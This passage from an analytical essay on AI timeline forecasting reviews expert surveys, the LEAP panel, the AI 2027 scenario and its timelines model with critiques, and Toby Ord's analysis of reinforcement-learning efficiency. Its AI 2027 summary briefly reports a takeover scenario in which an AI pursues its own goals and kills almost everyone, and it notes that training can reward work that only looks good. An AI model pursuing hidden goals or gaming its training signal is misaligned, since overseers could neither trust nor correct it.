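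The date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by about 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for automating every occupation came forward by 48 years in that same year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, but reasoning models were still a year away. As with the weaker Metaculus question, the largest known shift came before o1.

AI Impacts ran its next survey around December 2024 and received 1,580 responses. In October 2025 its *FAQ* still said the results would be out soon, and AI Impacts published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The words "sooner than we thought" suggest that expected dates had moved earlier again, as they had on the platforms at the end of 2024. The answers date from about when OpenAI announced o3, but they were still unpublished while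 timelines were lengthening in 2025.

Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open maths problem. The example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in the same month that AI Impacts published the survey.

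By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture among the long-standing problems resolved with AI's help that year.

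With a constant yearly chance, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of a solution within the 21 months that it took. Hundreds of proofs are much better evidence that the researchers had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics than a single proof, which could have been a fluke.

They made this mistake about a subject that suits reasoning models well, and o1 had been available for about three months when they answered. Todd, who had forecast a 7% chance by December 2027, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many of the researchers may have assumed the same.

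*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that the survey respondents may be unusually optimistic about their field. The maths results weaken this common objection, because the respondents were decades too pessimistic about mathematics. The results do not show that the 2047 forecast for HLMI was wrong, since HLMI also requires machines to do every manual job.

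### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people monthly since summer 2025, which avoids one weakness of the AI Digest comparison. Its experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes the institute as saying that it approached the people policymakers and business leaders would be most likely to consult. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting geopolitical events. The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says that little earlier work had systematically mapped the views of both experts and the public.

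LEAP asked about AGI dates in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The standard for human performance stays fixed at its 2025 level.

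In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | |
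| Date, assuming that it does | 2050 | 2047 | |
| AI does 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The figure of 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that agreement comes by year *t*, assuming it comes before 2100. Then

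P(agreement by *t*) = 0.8 × *F*(*t*), which reaches 50% when *F*(*t*) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

The experts put *F* at 25% for 2039, 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. That date is approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately, but a comparison with an ordinary median should use a date in the late 2050s.

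That is much later than most of the dates in the earlier sections, and the definition does not explain most of the difference. Unlike the Metaculus version, LEAP's AGI does not require a robot. Lifland's TED-AI sets a higher standard in most respects, since it has to match top experts rather than the 90th percentile, yet Lifland's median that April was about mid-2033. LEAP also sets a cost limit and requires a majority to agree, which could happen some time after the technology exists, but a gap of more than twenty years must mostly come from different expectations about AI.

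### What changed between summer 2025 and spring 2026

The institute first asked about AGI dates in the eighth wave, so the results cannot show whether the panel's AGI timelines had moved. It did repeat a question from the first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists answered on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

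| People who answered both times | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The table follows the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so new respondents cannot explain the rise. Of these, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters moved most. The outcome they most often chose as most likely went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

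The superforecasters' other answers changed similarly. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, the experts usually predicted more progress when the two groups disagreed. By the eighth wave, the superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks.

The impact question has only two readings, so it would not show a dip between them. The Metaculus median moved later until about January 2026 and then started to move earlier again, and LEAP's panellists could have shifted in the same way. Their higher forecasts in spring 2026 fit the third move in timelines but provide little evidence about the second.

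### LEAP's forecasts against outcomes

Short-term results have mostly exceeded the panel's forecasts, sometimes within weeks. In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

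That miss was less severe than it looks because the problem set had only 15 questions. GPT-5.2 got its 33% by solving five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A few lucky solutions can change the score a lot. But Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, and the experts had not expected a score near that for years.

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI Digest's younger and more excitable respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. The best score was about 40% by then and had reached 94% by September 2026.

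METR's time horizon also nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast while the survey was still open. When the eighth wave opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The experts' longer forecast looks even more cautious. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in mid-2030 is about 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take almost three years. METR's 50% horizon had been doubling every four to seven months. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months after Mythos, it would pass 8 hours in early 2027. Some panellists may have expected METR to run out of suitable tasks, which would delay the measurement without delaying the AI. Otherwise, their forecast implies a very sharp slowdown.

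Forecasters also underestimated AI use at work and AI companies' revenue. Most panellists expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point.

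An early review of these forecasts is biased towards finding underestimates, because a forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low as soon as a score passes it, but cannot be proved too high until that month. This bias cannot explain misses as large as those on FrontierMath, though. The institute had also reported in a September 2025 paper that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. In Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less.

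The experts also disagreed widely about mathematics. In 2025 a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If the chance is the same every year, a 30% chance by the end of 2040 implies a 50% chance by about 2055. So the most doubtful quarter of LEAP's experts were about as doubtful as the typical researcher in AI Impacts' survey, or more so, and the rest expected a solution sooner.

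### The "slow progress" scenario and the 23% figure

LEAP's first wave also described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, which the institute called slow, moderate and rapid progress. When the institute published the results in November 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress.

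In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It matches a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and it writes three-minute songs as good as a major label's. Household robots make coffee and unload dishwashers, slowly and with some help. The scenario describes what AI can do at a reasonable cost, whether or not people use it. Panellists could not choose a scenario in which AI stayed roughly where it was in 2025.

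The critic thought this could anchor people's answers. If "slow" already means large advances, a panellist who expects very little progress may begin to think their own view is extreme. A co-author of the report replied that panellists were choosing the scenario that best matched their views, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The co-author added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

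The critic was right that a lower option would have made the answers easier to interpret, but went too far in calling the slow scenario AGI or nearly AGI. In that scenario, AI can do half of the eight-hour jobs in one occupation, which is far short of LEAP's own definition of AGI, and people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. By late 2026, that last part had already turned out to be too cautious about mathematical proofs.

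A second objection led to a correction. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and Gizmodo repeated this. Panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

The share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" does not determine the probability that a majority will choose it. A panellist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030 would answer 23% but see no chance of a majority. The answer would be the same from a panellist who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that no one will. In general, an expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance of a majority from zero to 46%. The upper limit corresponds to a 46% chance that exactly half the panel chooses "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody does.

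The report's author initially defended the probability wording, arguing that the question used the panel's collective judgement to settle the outcome. A blogger called titotal also criticised the wording, and by 2 December 2025 the institute had changed both the report and the announcement. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not change the scenarios.

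The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on the panel's future opinion, but it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so the 80% is a probability.

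## AI 2027 and other scenarios that assumed continued reinforcement learning

A scenario explains how AI would get from one level of ability to the next, which surveys and prediction platforms rarely do. Readers can therefore check which steps have to succeed for its predicted date to hold. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, almost seven months after o1's release. Nearly a million people visited its website within a few weeks.

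AI 2027's main technical assumption is that reinforcement learning will keep improving AI agents as companies apply it to longer and more varied tasks. In the scenario, the agents become better at coding than any human engineer in early 2027, then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives in December.

### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, before any reasoning model came out. According to *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, which was then 2027. Thomas Larsen joined later, Romeo Dean worked on the computing and security forecasts, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the text more engaging.

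The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and started over, many times. The group also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people.

Reasoning models had little to do with the choice of 2027. METR's time horizon, which the authors later used to support the date, was not available when they chose it. Lifland told AXRP that the team made the timeline forecast fairly late, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. By April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028, but the story was still set in 2027.

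Kokotajlo had expected something like reasoning models. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, predicted the rise of chains of thought and inference scaling. By 2024, as Lifland recalls, he thought models were already good at most things except long tasks, which require an agent to notice its mistakes and change its approach when it is stuck. Companies had done little training on those skills, so a few more orders of magnitude of training might be enough. Reinforcement learning on long tasks trains those skills, and o1 was early evidence that it could work.

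### From coding agents to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The story begins with the company's computing power. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and by late 2025 OpenBrain is building data centres that could train a model with 10²⁸, 500 times as many. Building them requires money and chips, whatever training method the company uses.

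OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. The table shows how fast it makes algorithmic progress (finding better ways to build and train AI) compared with what its researchers would achieve without AI.

| Date in the story | What AI can do | Algorithmic progress | What the step needs from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 codes well but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5 times as fast | More gains on code, which is easy to check |
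| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 times | Gains on much longer tasks |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a Superhuman Coder | 4 times | Gains on work that is hard to check |
| August 2027 | AI outperforms the best humans at all AI research | 25 times | A way to teach research taste |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | | Perhaps little, if AI has found better ways to learn |

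In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously on a growing collection of video games, coding problems and research tasks, and updates the model every day. It also spends about $4 billion a year paying people to record themselves doing long tasks.

Agent-3 depends on two further advances. One lets the model think in a richer internal format than text. The other is a training loop called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain first gets better answers from the model by letting it think for longer, use tools or consult other AIs. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reach those answers quickly. The improved model can reach still better answers when it thinks for longer, so OpenBrain repeats the process.

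Early versions of this loop already worked on easily checked maths and code in 2025. In AI 2027, it also works on more subjective tasks because models have become good enough at judging the results. The March 2027 date depends heavily on this assumption. If models judge badly, the loop trains them to produce work that only looks good.

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI model Agent-3 to do the work of 50,000 copies of its best human coder, each working 30 times as fast. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need chips and extra coding brings diminishing returns. Agent-3 also lacks research taste, which is hard to train because feedback is slow and data is scarce. OpenBrain therefore has Agent-3 build new training environments. In one, a thousand copies share a few hundred chips and some research problems,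 and they earn higher scores for more impressive results.

AI 2027 estimated the time from each milestone to the next by asking how long humans alone would need, then dividing by the speedup from AI. Lifland gave a rough example on AXRP. If humans would take three years to get from a Superhuman Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes about seven months. The calculation assumed no increase in the supply of chips. Its weakest input was the number of years humans would need, for which AI 2027 had no good measure.

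Reinforcement learning matters less near the end of AI 2027. Agent-3 discovers much more efficient learning algorithms, which are used in Agent-4, and Agent-5 may use a completely new approach. The scenario therefore depends on the methods of 2025 working for about two more years, until AI can do most AI research itself, but not on their scaling all the way to superintelligence.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) questioned why people who expected AGI soon were also enthusiastic about reinforcement learning. If an AI that learns like a human is really close, Patel argued, there is little point in training today's models on one checkable skill after another. *AI 2027* provides one answer, because in its scenario that training produces an AI coder, which then helps to develop an AI that learns better. This answer fails if training on checkable skills cannot produce such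 a coder.

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which intensifies the race, and signs later emerge that Agent-4 is pursuing its own goals. The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control. The authors thought the first ending more likely.

### The original timelines model

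*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a separate quantitative forecast published with the AI 2027 story, estimated when a company would have a Superhuman Coder (SC). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, added its own estimates. The forecast used two methods, both simulations that drew their inputs at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen.

The first method extends METR's trend. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ends at the horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need. Lifland's central estimate of that horizon was ten years of human work, while Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The method then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than those they have released.

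Reasoning models affected this forecast mainly through its assumption about how fast the time horizon doubles. METR's data since the start of 2024 implied a doubling time of 3.5 months, half the long-run figure of seven, and Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5. METR had suggested that the acceleration might come from training models to act as agents. The faster pace might last if companies could scale up that training much further, but growth would slow again if the gain came from a few easy improvements.

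Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The argument for faster doublings is that long tasks mostly draw on the same skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may require many new skills, but an AI that can do a 100-year task may need to learn little more to do a 500-year task.

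If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings at a constant pace take *nT* months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

With *T* = 4.5 and a starting horizon of 15 minutes, the two assumptions give these results:

| 80% time horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
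|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 256 hours, about a month and a half of work | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 20,000 hours, ten years of work | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 |

Projections with constant and shortening doubling times differ little at first but greatly later on. Counting from March 2025, Lifland's ten-year threshold arrives in April 2031 if the doubling time stays constant and in April 2028 if it keeps shortening. The choice of threshold also matters much less if the doubling time shortens, because Lifland's then comes eight months after Jurkovic's instead of 28.

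If the recent acceleration was temporary and the first doubling takes seven months, every figure in the last two columns rises by 56%. Lifland's threshold then takes 114 months to reach at a constant pace, or 57 with shortening doublings. Doubts about agent training alone could therefore push the forecast date back by more than three years at a constant pace, or nearly two with shortening doublings.

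Both methods also assumed that AI would speed up AI research before the SC arrived. In Lifland's version, AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once there was an SC. Without this speedup, Lifland's median from the second method would have been four years later.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". The forecasters first estimated when AI would reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research tasks that also appeared in the AI Digest survey. They thought this score was about what the best human could achieve in eight hours. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

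| Remaining gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tasks of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning a particular company's work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
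| Anything the list missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The third row is largely a forecast of how well reinforcement learning will generalise. To close the gap in that row, an AI has to work from a vague description, with no tests to check whether its code is right. FutureSearch's estimate of how long this would take was three times Lifland's and six times Jurkovic's. This row accounts for more of the difference between FutureSearch's total and Lifland's than any other row.

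Jurkovic estimated that automatic feedback was worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench, about a third of the whole gap, which implies a total of 12 to 24 months. An AI that could already do very long coding projects would probably have closed half of that gap, leaving 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic also thought that training on easily checked tasks might carry over well to other work, and settled on a median of three months, half the low end of that range. The median therefore reflects considerable optimism about reinforcement learning.

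*Comments on AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected to the whole method, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply pointed out that with earlier benchmarks, it had been more obvious that solving them was far from enough for superhuman coding. The last row of the table is the model's allowance for unknown gaps, and Lifland's 5.5 months looks small if the critique is right.

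### The story's date and the authors' forecasts

The SC arrives in March 2027 in the story. The forecasters' own medians were later.

| April 2025 forecast for the SC (median) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | August 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall view | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

With Lifland's inputs, the benchmarks-and-gaps model gave 2027 as the most likely year for superhuman coding and December 2028 as the median. Lifland's overall median was 2030, to allow for the chance that the model was wrong or incomplete. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch said it had added a year to its own forecast because governments might intervene, AI companies might have setbacks, or the companies might give superhuman coding a lower priority than the model assumed.

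The original model also contained two errors that made its dates too early. One concerned diminishing returns. If AI doubles the speed at which researchers work, progress doubles at first, but the researchers then run out of easy improvements sooner. The model left out this second effect. Lifland's correction in May 2025 added 13 months to the median from the time horizon method and 8 months to the median from benchmarks and gaps. After several smaller changes, the two medians were February 2029 and March 2030.

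The other error was a bug that the forecasters disclosed in December 2025. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, AI should have multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.87 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code multiplied it by 3.06. Correcting this would have moved the model's median about nine months later.

Neither correction concerned the limits of reinforcement learning, but corrections of this kind were part of the second move in timelines. The AI Futures Project says Lifland's median AGI date slipped by two years between April and July 2025 because of corrections to the timelines model and because of "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools could make programmers slower.

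### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, a blogger and computational physicist who later objected to LEAP's 23% figure. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal examined the model's code as well as its written description. Most of the post was about the original version, but titotal thought most of the objections also applied to the May update.

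The first criticism was of the shape of the curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, or 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave 2026 as the most likely year for an SC. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, but under the formula above, starting with these extra doublings delays Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months.

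Lifland answered that nobody should apply the shortening curve to such a short horizon, because the argument for it is much stronger for long tasks. This is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for starting the curve at 15 minutes, as the original model did. The May version starts the shortening later in many of its simulations.

titotal also doubted that long tasks become easier to learn. An amateur can do many week-long jobs by following tutorials, while a year-long project needs someone with years of experience, and there are fewer examples of such work for a model to learn from. This objection is strongest for models that learn mainly by imitating text. Reinforcement learning can generate its own examples, although each attempt at a year-long task would be expensive and might be hard to grade.

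The second criticism concerned past data. The simulation added AI's help with research to every curve, so even the "exponential" option grew faster than an exponential. When titotal ran Jurkovic's version backwards, it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

METR had only 11 data points, too few to determine the shape. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, and both matched about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. Several of titotal's other curves differ mainly in what they assume about the faster pace since 2024:

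| Assumption about the pace since 2024 | Horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Horizon reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agent training or chains of thought have permanently raised it | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| It is temporary, and METR's long-run trend returns | 2031 | 2035 |
| It continues briefly, then the horizon levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves. They are useful here because they show how much of a forecast can depend on whether the gains from the new training methods last. The difference between the first two rows is about four years for Jurkovic's threshold and about six for Lifland's.

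The third criticism was about a graph that accompanied *AI 2027* and that Kokotajlo and Alexander had used when discussing new models. It showed the time horizon rising steeply through the available data towards a superhuman coder in March 2027, but the forecasting model had not produced the curve. According to the caption, each doubling became 15% easier, while the forecasting model used 10%. The first version of the graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Lifland confirmed that the curve gave only a rough idea of the forecasting model, so a new data point that fell on it was not evidence for the forecast.

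titotal also found that the simulation did not use the RE-Bench curve described in the text. The fitted curve predicted a score of 1.5 sometime in 2026, but the forecasters had entered their own dates. Lifland's 80% range, for example, ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

### What the authors conceded and defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal for finding the mistakes and paid a $500 reward. They apologised for the graph and agreed that the RE-Bench stage might be unnecessary. They also agreed that the text should explain the hidden acceleration in the "exponential" option and the adjustments to the RE-Bench dates. They dropped one argument for shortening doublings, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal had pointed out, quicker releases would make past progress look faster than it was.

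They argued that a forecast should account for factors the data cannot measure. There is too little evidence to settle how AI will affect AI research or what time horizon a superhuman coder needs, but a model that leaves these questions out still makes implicit assumptions about them. Lifland called the forecast the "least bad" one available. He said that even without assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, the rest of the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The May version gave roughly 25% to 40%.

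Other responses to titotal's critique were also divided. *The practical value of flawed models*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised it, and its author had already set the chance that doubling times would shorten to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argued that titotal went too far in several places in demanding a close match with past data.

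titotal was right that the data could not justify the shortening curve, and the authors largely admitted that their choice rested on judgement. Later measurements have not settled the matter. METR's 3.1 hours for Mythos in May 2026 is about 3.6 doublings above 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that should take 16 months, and with shortening doublings 14. It took a little over 14, but two months is too small a difference to choose between the curves. The result does count against a return to seven-month doublings, which would have taken about 25 months.

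### Other scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, three months before o1. Like *AI 2027*, it treats AGI by 2027 as a serious possibility and predicts that automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence. Most of its case assumes that two older trends continue, with training computation and algorithmic efficiency each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year.

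Reinforcement learning plays a smaller but important part in Aschenbrenner's argument. Models at the time could think usefully for only the equivalent of a few minutes. Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their own errors, so that they could work on a problem for the equivalent of months. The reasoning models that followed fit this idea well. But his scenario also relied on continued gains from larger models, and the reported pretraining slowdown in late 2024 was evidence against those gains. *AI 2027*, written partly after o1, relies much more on reinforcement learning and has OpenBrain run it almost continuously.

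Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published less than two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to turn a new ability into a reliable product, and other organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Both steps are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

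Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that reinforcement learning will keep producing rapid gains on maths and code and still expect slow change elsewhere. An AI can practise a game millions of times in simulation, but many real jobs provide feedback only slowly and at a cost. *AI 2027* avoids much of this delay because its crucial steps happen inside one AI company, which writes its own software, runs its own experiments and doesn't need to wait for customers. A Superhuman Coder in 2027 would surprise many forecasters, but it would not by itself refute a prediction of slow change in the rest of the economy.

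## The argument in 2025 that gains from reasoning training would run out

The dates in *AI 2027* depended on reinforcement learning continuing to produce better agents for about two more years. During 2025, many people came to doubt this. They argued that the training wasted computation, that most of its benefit came from letting models think for longer, that improvement on problems with checkable answers was not carrying over to other work, and that models still could not learn on the job. These doubts became prominent after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Much of the public considered the model a flop, although Wiblin notes that it was right on the existing trend.

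### How little a model learns from each attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, set out the efficiency problem in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (October 2025). He compared how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning (RL) with how much it gets from pretraining.

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and is then given the right answer. Identifying one of GPT-4's roughly 100,000 tokens takes about 16 bits of information. A model that has already learned a lot can predict much of this from the context, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of training. As a rough check, GPT-4's parameters hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits and the model trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

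With a pass/fail reward, the model writes a whole attempt and then finds out only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the result carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

This is exactly 1 bit at a 50% success rate and less at any other, because a result that almost always comes out the same way tells the model little. At a 1% success rate,

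*H*(0.01) ≈ 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

In pretraining, a model gets 3 bits from a single token. The table shows how many tokens a model has to write to get 3 bits from reinforcement learning if each attempt is 100,000 tokens long.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens written for 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 300,000 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 640,000 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 3.7 million |
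| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 204 million |

Training is therefore slow on problems that are much too hard for the model. It is also slow on problems the model nearly always solves, which matters to a company trying to get reliability above 99%.

Ord's estimate of one in a million assumes longer attempts than those of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a maths competition in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. At those lengths, pretraining provides roughly 36,000 to 69,000 times as much information per token as reasoning training. On METR's much longer tasks, o3 could use up to 16 million tokens, and Ord guessed that about a million of them were output. Reasoning training would then provide one bit per million tokens, compared with 3 bits per token for pretraining, a ratio of about three million, or "on the order of" a million. The gap widens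 as tasks get longer, which is a problem for any forecast that depends on agents learning month-long projects.

Ord cautioned that the ratio might overstate the problem because it compares the most a model could learn. Models may not absorb everything in their pretraining data, and much of that data, such as the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, is of little use. A company can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit of information.

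### The second figure of a million

Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used actual results to estimate the returns. He used two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, a maths competition. A roughly hundredfold increase in the computation used for thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

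On a logarithmic scale, a line with half the slope needs twice as many orders of magnitude to rise by the same amount, so Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. A chart from the launch of o3 was roughly consistent with this, showing scores rising from 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Pretraining computation grew about 100-fold with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and earlier research suggested that such a step improved performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference computation. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching one of these steps would take a million times more reinforcement learning computation.

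The two figures of a million measure different things. The earlier one is a ratio of information per unit of computation, and the later one is how much a company would have to scale up reinforcement learning to get one large improvement. 80,000 Hours said that reinforcement learning might be a millionth as efficient as pretraining, which is close to the earlier figure, but did not mention that this figure compares upper limits.

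Poor returns from reinforcement learning hardly mattered at first because companies used so little computation on it. If reinforcement learning uses *r* times as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training computation by (1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*), which is close to 1 when *r* is very small.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining, before the increase | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training cost |
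|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
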